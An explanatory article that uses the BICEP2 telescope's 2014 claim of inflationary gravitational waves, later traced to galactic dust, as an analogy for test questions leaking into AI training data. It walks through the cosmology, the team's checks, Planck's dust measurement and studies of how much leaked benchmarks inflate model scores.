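# Contamination mistaken for a signal: the dust in BICEP2's data and the test questions in AI training data

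## What the two measurements are meant to show

Contamination is anything that adds to a measurement without being part of the quantity being measured. In March 2014, the team behind BICEP2, a microwave telescope at the South Pole, announced a pattern in the oldest light in the universe and attributed it to gravitational waves from the first instant after the Big Bang. Much of the signal turned out to come from dust in our own galaxy. Tests of AI systems can be contaminated too. A language model learns from enormous amounts of text, a good deal of it copied from the web, and that text sometimes includes the questions researchers later use to test the model. The model's score then rises, even though its ability may not have improved.

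### The oldest light and its polarization

For roughly its first 380,000 years, the universe was a hot plasma of free electrons and atomic nuclei, and light could not travel far before an electron scattered it. As the plasma cooled, the electrons and nuclei joined into atoms, which hardly scatter such light, and the universe became transparent. The light that escaped then still reaches us from every direction. The expansion of the universe has stretched its wavelength about 1,100 times, into the microwave range, so astronomers call it the cosmic microwave background, or CMB. Bucher (2026) stresses in *Update on the Physics of the Cosmic Microwave Background (2015-2025)* that the physics of how it formed is fairly simple. Cosmologists can therefore calculate in some detail what the sky should look like and compare that with what they observe.

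Light vibrates at right angles to its path, and it is polarized when one orientation of vibration dominates. The CMB became slightly polarized when it last scattered off electrons. An electron that receives brighter light from two opposite sides than from the two sides at right angles to them scatters light that vibrates more strongly along one axis. The polarization therefore records how uneven the light was around those electrons. It is faint, a few millionths of a degree in temperature units.

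A polarization map looks like many short line segments that vary in length and tilt. Cosmologists split each map into two kinds of pattern. In an E-mode, the segments lie along the direction in which the pattern changes or at right angles to it, forming spokes or rings around a spot. In a B-mode, they slant at 45 degrees to that direction and form a pinwheel. Mirror reflection reverses the pinwheel but leaves the spokes and rings unchanged.

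This difference is useful because the two possible sources of the early unevenness have different symmetries. A wave of higher and lower density has only one special direction, its direction of travel, so the polarization it causes can only be parallel or perpendicular to that direction. Density variations therefore produce E-modes and, to a first approximation, no B-modes. A gravitational wave stretches space along one axis perpendicular to its path and squeezes it along another, which breaks the symmetry around the path and produces B-modes as well as E-modes.

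### Inflation, multipoles and r

These gravitational waves would come from inflation, a proposed burst of nearly exponential expansion at the beginning of the universe. The theory explains several puzzling features of the universe, such as its flatness, and holds that galaxies grew from quantum fluctuations that the expansion stretched to enormous size. The expansion should also have stretched fluctuations of the gravitational field, filling space with gravitational waves. *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2* (Ade, Aikin and colleagues, 2014) describes inflation as a vast extrapolation from tested physics, to energies near 10^16 GeV. That is several hundred billion times the energy of a collision in the largest particle accelerator, which is why a trace of inflation in the sky would matter so much.

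Cosmologists measure how much a map varies at each angular size (its power) and label the sizes with a number, the multipole ℓ. The angle in degrees is roughly 180 divided by ℓ. The B-modes from inflation should peak around ℓ = 80, which corresponds to patches about two degrees across, four times the width of the full moon. A gravitational wave stays nearly frozen while it is much longer than the distance light has covered since the Big Bang. Once that distance has grown to match the wavelength, the wave begins to oscillate, and the expansion of space then weakens it. By the time of last scattering, the short waves had already faded, and the very long ones had changed too little to cause much unevenness. The strongest imprint comes from waves that were just starting to oscillate, which span about two degrees on today's sky. There is a second, weaker chance to detect the B-modes below ℓ =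 10, but it requires surveying a large part of the sky.

Theory predicts the shape of this B-mode curve but not its height. The tensor-to-scalar ratio, r, expresses that height as the strength of the primordial gravitational waves ("tensor" perturbations) relative to that of the primordial density variations ("scalar" ones). Doubling r doubles the waves' B-mode power at every multipole, and an r of zero means there are no such waves. Cosmologists already know the density variations well, so measuring r would give the strength of the waves, and from it the energy scale of inflation. The BICEP2 team reported r = 0.20. *Optical characterization of the BICEP array 150 and 220/270GHz CMB polarimeters* (2026) gives the current tightest published limit as r < 0.036 at 95% confidence.

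Gravitational waves also affect the temperature of the CMB, but the much stronger effect of density variations hides their mark. Temperature maps alone, from the satellites WMAP and Planck, gave only loose upper limits of 0.29 and 0.26. B-modes have almost no such background, which is why researchers look for them. Even a clean detection would need some interpretation, because inflation is not the only possible source. *First constraints on causal sources of primordial gravitational waves* (2026) considers other early sources, whose B-modes would vary differently with angular scale.

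### Why the background is only nearly empty

The gravity of galaxies and dark matter slightly bends the path of CMB light on its way to us. This gravitational lensing distorts the E-mode pattern and turns a small part of it into B-modes. The lensing B-modes have about a hundredth of the power of the E-modes and, like them, peak near ℓ = 1000, or a fifth of a degree. Around ℓ = 80 they are much weaker but not negligible. According to Bucher, they equal the contribution from gravitational waves there when r is about 0.01. Since the power from gravitational waves is proportional to r, it would have been about twenty times the lensing power if r were really 0.20.

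Lensing bends all frequencies of light alike, so observing at a second frequency doesn't help remove its effect. Analysts instead use angular scale. They either fit the lensing curve at scales where it dominates and extend it to scales where it doesn't, or reconstruct the deflections from fine detail in the maps and subtract the B-modes those deflections must have caused.

Dust is a foreground, a source of light between us and the light under study. Dust grains in our galaxy, at about 20 degrees above absolute zero, glow faintly in microwaves. They tend to line up with the galaxy's magnetic field, and this alignment polarizes their glow. Because the field twists and tangles, the polarization pattern contains B-modes, some at the same angular scales as the inflationary signal.

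Dust produces the same type of pattern as the inflationary signal, over the same range of angular scales, but its frequency spectrum is different. Cosmologists usually plot their maps in units of CMB temperature, chosen so that the CMB has the same brightness at every frequency. The Planck satellite mapped the sky at nine frequencies from 30 to 857 GHz, and if the sky held nothing but the CMB, its nine temperature maps would look identical. They differ because dust dominates at the high frequencies and synchrotron radiation, emitted by fast electrons in the galaxy's magnetic field, dominates at the low ones. Dust and the signal are hard to tell apart only with a good map at a single frequency, and BICEP2 observed only at 150 GHz.

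### What a benchmark score stands for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare AI models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and separated each into the phenomenon it should measure, the task used to measure that phenomenon, and the metric that scores the answers. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether an answer exactly matches the stored one.

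As Kearns (2025) puts it in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, people want to know whether the system can do mathematics, because that decides whether it can be trusted with a tax return. Those particular word problems matter mainly as a sample from the much larger set that the benchmark's makers could have written. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the two quantities separate names. Benchmark accuracy is the share of right answers on this fixed set. Generalized accuracy is the share one would expect across the wider population of similar questions. The gap between them includes ordinary sampling noise. If the questions are a random sample from that population, a model that gets 80% of 200 questions right has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way.

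Whether that condition holds can depend on training. A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first set those numbers by having it predict the next word in vast amounts of text, much of it from websites such as Wikipedia and Reddit. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. In post-training, the developers then train the base model on narrower material, such as questions paired with good answers, or problems on which a program can check and reward the result.

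To test a model honestly, machine learning researchers have long divided their data in two, fitting the model on one part and reporting its accuracy on the other. A group that holds all the data can enforce this division, but nobody can enforce it for text from the web. Researchers publish a benchmark's questions, someone explains the solutions in a blog post, and a program that gathers text for the next model copies both. Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith.

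Benchmark contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close variants in what a model was trained on or can look up during the test. The definition includes close variants because they can help a model just as exact copies can. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and derivative discussions along with exact copies. Tuning a model toward the style of a benchmark without using its test questions is a different practice, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls "benchmaxxing".

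Whether having seen the answer counts as cheating depends on what the test is supposed to measure. If a test measures whether a model knows the capital of Mongolia, having read the answer somewhere is the ability being tested, but it defeats a test of reasoning. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) therefore treats earlier access as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score by a route other than the capability claimed. The evaluator has to decide what the test measures before anyone can say what contaminates it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators in its *Best Practice* guidance (2026) to define that target precisely and in advance.

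Angulo and colleagues illustrate the problem with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one of whom worked through every question while the other had the answer key. The scores alone don't show which student is which. Developers face much the same problem with a model if they look only at their usual training statistics. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that when test questions slip into post-training data, the training error falls and the benchmark score rises, just as they do when a model really improves.

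### One equation, two unknowns

Both cases fit one line:

measured = target + contamination + noise

For the sky, the measured quantity is B-mode power at some angular scale, the target is the part due to gravitational waves, and the contamination is the part due to dust and lensing. These parts add up to the measured power as long as their patterns are uncorrelated, and cosmologists fit their data as such a sum. For a benchmark, the measured quantity is the score, the target is the score the model would have earned if it had not been trained on the test questions, and the contamination is score inflation.

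Noise is the least troublesome part of either measurement, because more observing time or more test questions will reduce it, but they won't reduce contamination. Observing a dusty patch of sky for longer gives a more precise measurement of the target plus the dust, and testing with a thousand leaked questions instead of a hundred gives a smaller error bar around an inflated score.

Leave the noise aside for a moment and suppose that a telescope measures 10 units of power at one frequency. With T for the target and C for the dust,

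T + C = 10

Everything from "all signal" to "all dust" satisfies this. Now suppose the telescope also observes at a higher frequency, where dust is known to have four times the power and the CMB, in its own units, has the same power as before. It measures 34 units there:

T + 4C = 34

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 3C = 24, so the dust accounts for 8 of the original 10 units and the target for 2. This works because the contamination changes by a factor of *k* = 4 between the two measurements while the target stays the same. If *k* had been 1, the telescope would have measured 10 units again, and the astronomers would have had the same equation twice.

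Values of *k* close to 1 are nearly as bad once noise is included. If each measurement has an error of one unit, the error on C is about half a unit for *k* = 4, but about 14 units for *k* = 1.1. The value of *k* also has to be right. An astronomer who took it to be 5 would get 6 units of dust and 4 of signal from the same data, which is twice the true signal.

The exam works the same way. Give both students a new paper of equal difficulty, which neither has seen. The answer key is useless on it, so *k* is zero. Say the honest student scores 92 again and the other 70:

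ability + inflation = 92

ability = 70

The second student's score was inflated by 22 points. This is the reasoning behind fresh tests, and one reason NIST (2026) now offers to test models on data it keeps sequestered.

A reworded paper is another matter, and here there are real numbers. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, built 2,048 small programming tasks, each with a code-like key and four possible values to insert. Only a private list says which value belongs to which key, so no amount of skill can find the answer. Singh then trained pairs of adapters (small add-ons to an existing model), showing each adapter the answers to one half of the tasks, and compared the two on every task. The adapter that had not seen an answer scored about 25%, pure guessing among four values. The adapter that had seen it scored between 3.22 and 10.66 points higher. Singh repeated the comparison with the tasks paraphrased,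 and again with their data structures or function interfaces changed. Dividing the later gains by the original one gives *k*:

| Model and type of task | Gain on the exact task (points) | Gain after paraphrase | *k* | Gain after restructuring | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 3.22 | 3.21 | 1.00 | 3.28 | 1.02 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.20 | 7.50 | 1.04 | 2.80 | 0.39 |
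| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 10.66 | 10.31 | 0.97 | 5.60 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.26 | 4.09 | 0.96 | 4.51 | 1.06 |

After a paraphrase, *k* stays within a few hundredths of 1. Someone who suspected contamination, reworded the questions and got the same score would have learned almost nothing, much like an astronomer who observed the same patch twice at 150 GHz. Restructuring the tasks helped in only two of the four cases. The sizes of these gains are weak evidence about other benchmarks, since the tasks are artificial and the training presented each answer 64 times (32 in each of two formats), but the persistence under paraphrase is a reason to be wary of any retest that only changes the wording.

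Singh could measure the inflation directly because the experiment included an exposed and an unexposed version of the same model. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) defines the effect of contamination through the same comparison, between a contaminated model and a clean counterpart on one test. A model already on the market normally has no clean counterpart, so an evaluator has to change the test instead. New questions can reduce *k* to zero, but they may also be harder or easier than the old ones, which would also change the ability term. The effects of ability and exposure also do not always add up, because a model that would have solved a problem anyway gains no points from having seen it.

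## How the BICEP2 team tested its signal, and why dust passed

BICEP2 observed at only one frequency, so the team could not directly separate dust from gravitational waves. It could only rule out other explanations one at a time and estimate the dust from outside information. The team tested the instrument very thoroughly, but its estimate of the dust was much weaker, mostly because the necessary data were not yet public.

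### One frequency and one patch of sky

*BICEP2 II* (Ade, Aikin et al., 2014) describes a small telescope, with an aperture of 26 cm, that observed through the roof of a laboratory 800 meters from the geographic South Pole. It had 512 detectors at its focus, arranged in pairs. The detectors in each pair observed the same spot and responded to perpendicular polarizations, so the difference between them measured how polarized the spot was. The team disconnected 12 detectors as a diagnostic, and the other 500 all observed at 150 GHz. Between early 2010 and late 2012 the telescope made more than 17,000 scans of about 50 minutes each. The final map was the deepest polarization map yet made at these angular scales. It covers an effective area of 380 square degrees, a little under 1% of the sky, with noise of 87 billionths of a kelvin in each square degree.

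BICEP2 observed at a single frequency, although the team's previous telescope, BICEP1, had observed at 100, 150 and 220 GHz. BICEP1 had only 98 detectors, and three seasons of its data only limited r to below 0.70. The team needed far more sensitivity, and putting every detector at one frequency gave the deepest map at that frequency. BICEP2 mapped the sky more than ten times as fast as BICEP1. It was also the first telescope to use a new type of detector that the team could print on silicon wafers, and the team saw BICEP2 as a step toward larger arrays that would cover several frequencies.

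Bucher describes this as the general strategy of the time. Cosmologists widely accepted that a convincing detection would need maps at several frequencies, but ground-based teams planned to get their instruments working at lower frequencies first and add higher ones later. The atmosphere glows more brightly as frequency rises, so the best frequencies for measuring dust are also the hardest to observe from the ground. The Keck Array, BICEP2's successor at the Pole, got its first 100 GHz receivers for the 2014 season, too late for the March announcement.

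The team chose its patch of sky because it seemed to have little dust. The patch lies in what cosmologists call the Southern Hole, and maps of dust brightness showed it was at least ten times cleaner than average for sky at such high galactic latitudes. Caltech, one of the institutions behind the telescope, described it in its announcement as an area where "we can see clearly through our own Milky Way galaxy". The field also never sets at the South Pole, and BICEP1 had already observed it, so the team could compare the two sets of maps.

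The maps used to make this choice showed only how bright the dust was, but BICEP2 measured polarization. A patch with a tenth of the usual dust can still produce troublesome B-modes if the light from that dust is strongly polarized.

### What seven sigma excluded

*BICEP2 I* (Ade, Aikin and colleagues, 2014) reported more B-mode power at multipoles between 30 and 150 than lensing could produce. The best fit was r = 0.20 (+0.07/−0.05), and the data disfavored r = 0 at 7.0 sigma.

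To get these numbers, the team simulated 500 skies that contained ordinary density variations, lensing and the telescope's noise, and analyzed each one the same way as the real data. Further simulations added gravitational waves of various strengths. The team then calculated how probable the measured power was for each value of r. It was about 34 billion times more probable with r = 0.20 than with r = 0. If r were zero, chance would produce a ratio this large about three times in a trillion, which is equivalent to 7.0 sigma. A simpler comparison, which measured only how far the data lay from the simulations without gravitational waves, gave 5.3 sigma.

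Both figures test the same null hypothesis, that the measured power comes only from lensing and noise. Neither that hypothesis nor the alternative includes dust. In this fit only gravitational waves can add power, so any surplus at the right angular scales raises r, whatever caused it. The 7 sigma therefore shows that lensing and noise cannot account for the measured power, but not how much of the surplus comes from gravitational waves and how much from dust.

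The shape of the curve gave slight evidence against dust. The model with r = 0.20 fitted the data well, whereas the team expected the power from dust to roughly halve between ℓ = 45 and ℓ = 150. Dust should therefore matter most in the lowest multipole range, but when the team left that range out, r fell only to 0.19 and the significance to 6.4 sigma. This argument assumes that the dust in one small field has the average slope, and Ade and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had investigated how much the slope varies between small clean fields. They also observed that the B-modes were spread evenly over the map, as a cosmological signal would be and galactic emission generally would not.

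### Faults in the instrument

The simplest way to get false B-modes is a fault in the telescope. The team looked for faults with null tests, which it calls jackknifes. It divided the data into two halves that should show the same sky, made a map from each half, and subtracted one map from the other. Suppose that S is the sky, that a fault f affects only half A, and that noise is negligible:

A = S + f

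B = S

(A + B)/2 = S + f/2

(A − B)/2 = f/2

The average of the two maps and their difference contain the same amount of the fault, but the sky signal cancels in the difference. Any power in the difference beyond the expected noise points to a problem.

The team ran 14 such tests. It compared the first half of the observations with the second, scans to the left with scans to the right, data taken when the moon was up with data taken when it was down, and inner detectors with outer ones. Other tests split the data by the direction the telescope pointed and by its rotation about its own axis. The tests produced 112 probability values for the B-modes and for the correlation between E-modes and B-modes. If nothing is wrong, these values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about one below 0.01 and about one above 0.99, and the team found exactly one of each.

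Some tests on the E-modes failed, with probabilities of a few in a thousand or less. The team attributed these failures to tiny differences in calibration between the halves, which were detectable because the E-mode signal is hundreds of times stronger than the noise. The B-mode signal was at most about ten times the noise, so differences that small would not matter there. This explanation seems reasonable, and the B-mode results do not depend on it.

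Dust is in the sky in every season and every scan, so it cancels in the difference map just as gravitational waves would. A good telescope pointed at a dusty sky should therefore pass every null test.

A fault that affects all the data equally also cancels, so the team needed a different check for it. The team worried mainly about the shape of the beams, the small areas of sky from which the detectors collect light. If the two detectors of a pair look at slightly different spots, a difference in temperature between those spots registers as polarization. The team measured each detector's beam and then simulated observations of a sky with temperature variations but no polarization, so any B-modes in the result had to be false.

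The largest false signal came from pairs whose detectors pointed in slightly different directions, and the second largest from pairs with unequal sensitivity. The team fitted and removed both patterns from the real data, and subtracted a third effect caused by differences in beam shape. They also corrected for the remainder, which was equivalent to r = 0.001, far too small to account for the measured r of 0.20. But the simulations contained no dust, so they could not show whether dust had produced the B-modes.

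### A second telescope at the same frequency

The instrument could still have had faults that nobody on the team had thought of, and the best protection against those is another telescope. The Keck Array consists of five receivers much like BICEP2's, and all five observed at 150 GHz until the end of the 2013 season. The team calculated the cross-spectrum, which measures the power that maps have in common, between the BICEP2 map and preliminary Keck maps from 2012 and 2013. Noise in one telescope is unrelated to noise in the other, so it averages out, as does a fault that only one of them has.

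The excess at low multipoles was still there. It also appeared, at about 3 sigma, in the cross-spectrum with BICEP1, whose detectors used a different technology. BICEP2's own spectrum had two suspiciously high points near ℓ = 220. The team had warned against reading much into them, and they were absent from the cross-spectrum with Keck.

After this there was little reason to doubt that the B-modes really came from the sky. But two telescopes observing at 150 GHz receive the same dust emission at the same strength. This is the *k* = 1 case from the earlier example, where the second measurement only repeats the first equation.

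### Synchrotron radiation

For synchrotron radiation, unlike dust, the team had a measured polarization map at a frequency where the contamination is strong, the WMAP satellite's all-sky map at 23 GHz. The team scaled this map to 150 GHz, using the measured rate at which synchrotron radiation fades with frequency, and calculated its cross-spectrum with the BICEP2 map.

In this field the WMAP map is mostly noise, but its cross-spectrum with BICEP2's map can still set a useful limit on synchrotron radiation because the noise in the two maps is independent. The estimated synchrotron contribution was equivalent to r = 0.0008 ± 0.0041, or 0.0014 ± 0.0071 under a more cautious assumption about how synchrotron radiation fades with frequency. Even two error bars above the larger estimate, it would supply less than a tenth of the measured 0.20. Nobody has had to retract this measurement, but it could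 not limit the dust, which is very faint at 23 GHz.

### Estimating dust without a map of it

The equivalent map for dust would have shown polarization at a high frequency. The Planck satellite had observed polarization at 353 GHz, where dust dominates, but Bucher points out that its 2013 data release covered only temperature. The BICEP2 team therefore had to build its dust maps from separate quantities. The polarized brightness of dust is its total brightness multiplied by the polarization fraction, *p*, and a map of B-modes also requires the direction of polarization at every point. Astronomers knew the total brightness fairly well, but they knew much less about the fraction and the directions in such a faint region.

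The published paper uses five models:

| Model | Source of the polarization fraction | Fraction in the BICEP2 field |
|---|---|---|
| FDS, a standard map of dust brightness | Assumed, the same everywhere | 5% |
| BSS, a spiral model of the galaxy's magnetic field | Scaled to WMAP's all-sky average of 3.6% | 5.7% |
| LSA, another spiral model | Scaled to the same average | 5.0% |
| PSM, a general model of the microwave sky | 15% at the source, reduced by averaging along the line of sight | 5.6% |
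| DDM1, based on Planck's map of dust brightness | Assumed, the same everywhere | 5% |

All five models predicted too little dust to explain the whole excess. The team would have had to multiply the predicted power by roughly 5 to 10. Subtracting each model's prediction separately lowered the best-fit r only to between 0.15 and 0.19.

The five models agreed, but they had too much in common to count as five separate pieces of evidence. Two assumed a polarization fraction of 5%, two took theirs from the same all-sky average, and the fifth began at 15% and came down to a similar value after averaging. If dust in this field was more polarized than usual, all five would be too low.

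A moderate error in *p* has a large effect because power is proportional to the square of the amplitude. For DDM1, Ade and colleagues give the relation

r ≈ 0.20 − 13*p*²

where *p* is a fraction, so that 5% is 0.05. The second term is the part of the apparent r that dust explains:

| Assumed polarization fraction | Part of r explained by dust | r left for gravitational waves |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.17 |
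| 8% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 13% | 0.22 | none |

Raising the polarization fraction from 5% to 13% multiplies it by 2.6 and the dust power by 2.6², or about 6.8, which is enough to remove the whole signal. The team correctly described 13% as well above the values researchers typically assumed, but it was still below the 15% from which the PSM model started. Dust could therefore reach 13% without exotic physics if there was less cancellation along the line of sight than that model predicted.

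The team also argued against dust by comparing its map with the patterns of polarized dust that four of the five models predicted. None showed a significant correlation. This would have been good evidence against dust if the models had the directions of polarization right, but those were partly guesswork too. A model with the right amount of dust but the wrong directions would not correlate with the BICEP2 map even if the map contained only dust. In the published paper, the team concedes that limitations of the models could explain the lack of correlation.

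### The Planck slide

The March preprint had a sixth model, DDM2, whose source became notorious. Accounts of the affair often say that the team took unpublished Planck data from a conference slide, which is substantially correct. The preprint cites slides from an April 2013 talk, Bernard (2013), in *The Planck Dust Polarization sky*, which presented Planck's polarization measurements at 353 GHz. In a note in the published paper, the BICEP2 team confirms that it based DDM2 on "information taken from *Planck* conference talks", but the note does not describe how the team extracted the numbers.

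A picture in a talk is a poor substitute for data because it lacks error estimates for each point, and a reader cannot tell which corrections still need to be made. Bernard warned on one slide that noise biases the measured polarization fraction. Unpolarized light from distant galaxies also lowers the measured fraction, and it can make up a substantial share of the total brightness where dust is faint. If dust and distant galaxies contribute 100 units of light each, and 10 units of the dust's light are polarized, the map shows a polarization fraction of 5%, although the dust's own fraction is 10%. The critics who reanalyzed the data corrected for this effect, and their correction raised the fraction.

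The team dropped DDM2 from the published version. By then the Planck collaboration had published a paper on dust polarization, but it covered only regions where Planck's systematic errors were small and dust dominated the emission, which excluded the BICEP2 field. The BICEP2 team concluded that the information behind DDM2 had "unquantifiable uncertainty".

### The comparison with BICEP1 at 100 GHz

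Only one of the team's checks compared the B-modes themselves at two frequencies. BICEP1 had mapped the same field at 100 GHz, where dust is fainter in CMB units than at BICEP2's 150 GHz, by a factor of about 2.4 with the dust temperature and spectrum the team assumed for DDM1. The cross-spectrum between the two frequencies should therefore have about 0.4 times the power of BICEP2's own spectrum if the excess is dust, the same power if it comes from the CMB, and about 2.5 times the power if it is synchrotron radiation, which brightens toward low frequencies.

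This was the right test, with *k* well away from 1, but the 100 GHz map was too noisy for it. The cross-spectrum detected the excess at only about 3 sigma, so the error was roughly a third of the signal. The predictions for the CMB (1) and for dust (0.4) were less than two such errors apart, so even a result exactly equal to the CMB prediction could not have confidently excluded dust.

The result favored the CMB, and the published paper reports that it disfavored dust at 1.7 sigma. The team checked this figure with 500 simulations in which the excess had the frequency spectrum of dust. In 45 of them, the likelihood ratio between the two explanations was more extreme than in the real data, so if the excess had been entirely dust, a result at least this extreme would have turned up about one time in eleven.

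Dust fades toward 100 GHz and synchrotron radiation brightens, so the right mixture of the two could in principle have imitated the CMB in this test. The 23 GHz map made this unlikely, because the amount of synchrotron radiation required would have shown up there.

The March preprint had given a stronger figure, 2.2 sigma against dust, because the team had fitted the frequency spectrum of all the B-mode power, including the part due to lensing. Lensing B-modes are CMB light and have the CMB's spectrum whatever the source of the excess, so including them made the total look more like the CMB. For the published version, the team fitted only the excess over lensing.

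The case for gravitational waves had two steps. The first, that the B-modes exceeded noise and lensing, had 7 sigma evidence. The second, that the excess was not mainly dust, had only 1.7 sigma evidence and a set of models with an assumed polarization fraction. Both steps had to hold, so the case was only about as strong as the second.

### The announcement and the published paper

The announcement on March 17, 2014 had little of this caution. The headline of Harvard University's *BICEP2 2014 Results* (2014) was "First Direct Evidence of Cosmic Inflation". The press release *First direct evidence of cosmic inflation* (2014) quotes Clem Pryke, one of the team's leaders, as saying that they had been looking for a needle in a haystack and "instead we found a crowbar". In the same release, the Harvard theorist Avi Loeb, who was not an author, called the results a "smoking gun for inflation".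 Carey (2014) wrote in *Physicists Find Evidence of Cosmic Inflation*, an article for Stanford, that the data included the first images of gravitational waves. That article now carries an editor's note warning that the interpretation has changed with more data.

The preprint released with the announcement had not been peer-reviewed, and its first page listed the journal as still to be determined. The team was more careful in the preprint than in the press material. They identified the lack of a polarized dust map as the main uncertainty in their foreground estimates, and wrote in one figure caption that the probability of each dust model being right was "hard to assess". They also put their measurements online for others to analyze. But a reader of the abstract learned only that the available models predicted foregrounds considerably smaller than the signal, and that r = 0 was still disfavored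 at 5.9 sigma after subtracting the best dust estimate.

The journal version appeared in June. The value of r and the 7.0 sigma were the same as before, as one would expect of numbers that the team had calculated without any dust. The statements about dust had changed:

| Subject | March preprint | June publication |
|---|---|---|
| Dust as the source of the whole excess | "Implausible" that any known foreground dominates | Models too poorly constrained by public data to exclude it |
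| Number of dust models | Six, including DDM2 | Five |
| Earlier forecasts of foregrounds in clean regions (r of about 0.01 or less) | Far below the observed signal | The same, with a mention of "considerable uncertainties" |
| BICEP1 comparison | Dust disfavored at 2.2 sigma | Dust disfavored at 1.7 sigma |
| Conflict with limits from CMB temperature | A reason to consider extensions of the standard model | Possibly a sign of more dust than expected |

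The last row shows a warning sign that the team had from the start. Under the standard cosmological model, temperature data from Planck and other telescopes limited r to below 0.11, which the team said was in "moderately strong tension" with its own value of 0.20. The looser limit of 0.26 applies only if the model allows the primordial density variations to depart from their usual simple form. In March the team treated foregrounds as practically excluded and considered how the standard model might be extended, although a large amount of dust would have removed the conflict without new physics.

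On June 5, before the paper came out, the astrophysicist David Spergel argued at a meeting of the American Astronomical Society that the B-modes could come from dust in our own galaxy. In a note added to the published paper, Ade and colleagues answer some of the objections raised by Spergel and two co-authors, Raphael Flauger and Colin Hill. One was that the BICEP1 comparison might not properly allow for chance variation between patches of sky. Another was that noise in the dust templates might have hidden a correlation with the BICEP2 map. The team replied that its method included the variation automatically and that noise does not bias a cross-spectrum. Neither reply addressed the larger problem that nobody outside the Planck collaboration had good data on how polarized the dust in this field was.

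More than a decade later, Bucher calls the episode a "false alarm" and attributes it to a misestimate of the polarized dust. That seems fair, though the timing of the announcement was also partly to blame. The team knew that Planck would soon release polarization data and that the Keck Array was already observing at 100 GHz. By June the team was asking for these data, and above all for a direct cross-correlation of its maps with Planck's at 353 GHz.

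## How the dust was measured and subtracted, and how well that works now

The BICEP2 team wanted to compare its maps directly with Planck's, and the two collaborations published a comparison in 2015. Other researchers started sooner, using the measurements that the BICEP2 team had put online, and two papers from May 2014 challenged the team's dust estimates. Flauger, Hill and Spergel argued that dust significantly contaminated the BICEP2 field. *A joint analysis of Planck and BICEP2 B modes* (Mortonson and Seljak, 2014) showed that the measurements did not require gravitational waves.

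### Refitting the BICEP2 data with dust

Mortonson and Seljak added dust to the BICEP2 team's model and assumed very little about its amount. Planck's observations of other regions had shown that dust power falls gently toward smaller angular scales, roughly as ℓ^−0.42, and that this shape hardly depends on how dusty a region is. The height of the curve varies enormously. They therefore fixed the shape and allowed any height up to 0.03 µK² at ℓ = 100. (The unit is a millionth of a kelvin, squared. About 0.01 µK² of dust would be enough to produce BICEP2's excess.)

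A sky with dust and r = 0 fit the BICEP2 measurements better than one with r = 0.2 and no dust. Mortonson and Seljak then added CMB data from Planck and WMAP, which on their own limited r to below 0.13. The BICEP2 team had cited a slightly tighter limit of 0.11, because it included data from two more telescopes with finer resolution. Combining the BICEP2, Planck and WMAP data gave r < 0.11 and a preferred dust power of about 0.01 µK². These limits and all later ones in this section are at 95% confidence.

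The drop from 0.13 to 0.11 is weak evidence. It disappeared when the analysis used only the lower five of BICEP2's nine multipole ranges, so it came from the smaller angular scales. Those scales include the two high points near ℓ = 220 that were absent from the cross-spectrum with Keck. The more solid result is that the shape of BICEP2's spectrum could not rule out dust as the source of the whole excess. The comparison with BICEP1 at 100 GHz was also inconclusive. In Mortonson and Seljak's version, dust with r = 0 and a sky without dust differed by less than 2 in chi-squared, the usual measure of misfit, and chance easily produces a difference that small.

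They also roughly estimated the expected dust power by extrapolating Planck's results from elsewhere in the sky to the thin column of gas and dust in the BICEP2 field. This gave about 0.015 µK², five times the power in DDM2, the model based on the conference slides. They called the extrapolation rather uncertain, but it put the expected dust at or above the level of the excess.

How precisely would someone have to measure the dust for BICEP2's data to become useful again? Mortonson and Seljak simulated the case in which r is really zero and the excess is all dust:

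| Error on the dust power in the field | Limit on r |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.10 |

With a 30% error, the dust measurement adds almost nothing to what the other data already say about r.

### Planck's measurement of the field

In September 2014, the Planck collaboration published a measurement of polarized dust in a field centered on BICEP2's but somewhat larger (Planck Intermediate Results XXX). It observed the dust at 353 GHz and scaled the result down to 150 GHz. For multipoles between 40 and 120, it found a dust power of 0.013 ± 0.004 µK², where the error includes the noise and the uncertainty of the scaling. Dust at this level could account for the entire BICEP2 excess.

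Mortonson and Seljak added this measurement to their fit before their paper went to press, and their upper limit on r fell from 0.11 to 0.09. The new fit gave a 0.5% probability that r is above 0.14, which is roughly the value that one of the simplest models of inflation predicts.

The Planck result did not settle whether BICEP2's signal was all dust. Its error was about 30% of the measured value, and at the lower end of that range, some of the signal could still have come from gravitational waves. The Planck collaboration wrote that "the present uncertainties are large". Planck had also measured only the amount of dust, and two maps with the same amount of B-mode power can have completely different patterns. To show that the swirls in BICEP2's map were dust, someone had to find the same swirls in Planck's map.

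### Why 353 GHz separates the two

Dust brightens faster with frequency than an ideal glowing body at the same temperature would, so astronomers describe its spectrum with a modified blackbody:

brightness ∝ ν^β_d × B(ν, T_d)

Here ν is the frequency, B is the spectrum of an ideal glowing body at temperature T_d, and β_d is the dust spectral index. Dust with a larger index brightens faster with frequency. Planck's researchers had measured polarized dust in 400 patches of sky, each 10 degrees in radius, at intermediate distances from the plane of the galaxy. With the temperature set to 19.6 K, the average index was 1.59.

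For these values, polarized dust is about 25 times brighter in Planck's 353 GHz band than in BICEP2's 150 GHz band. The comparison is in CMB temperature units, so a B-mode pattern from the early universe should have the same strength in both maps.

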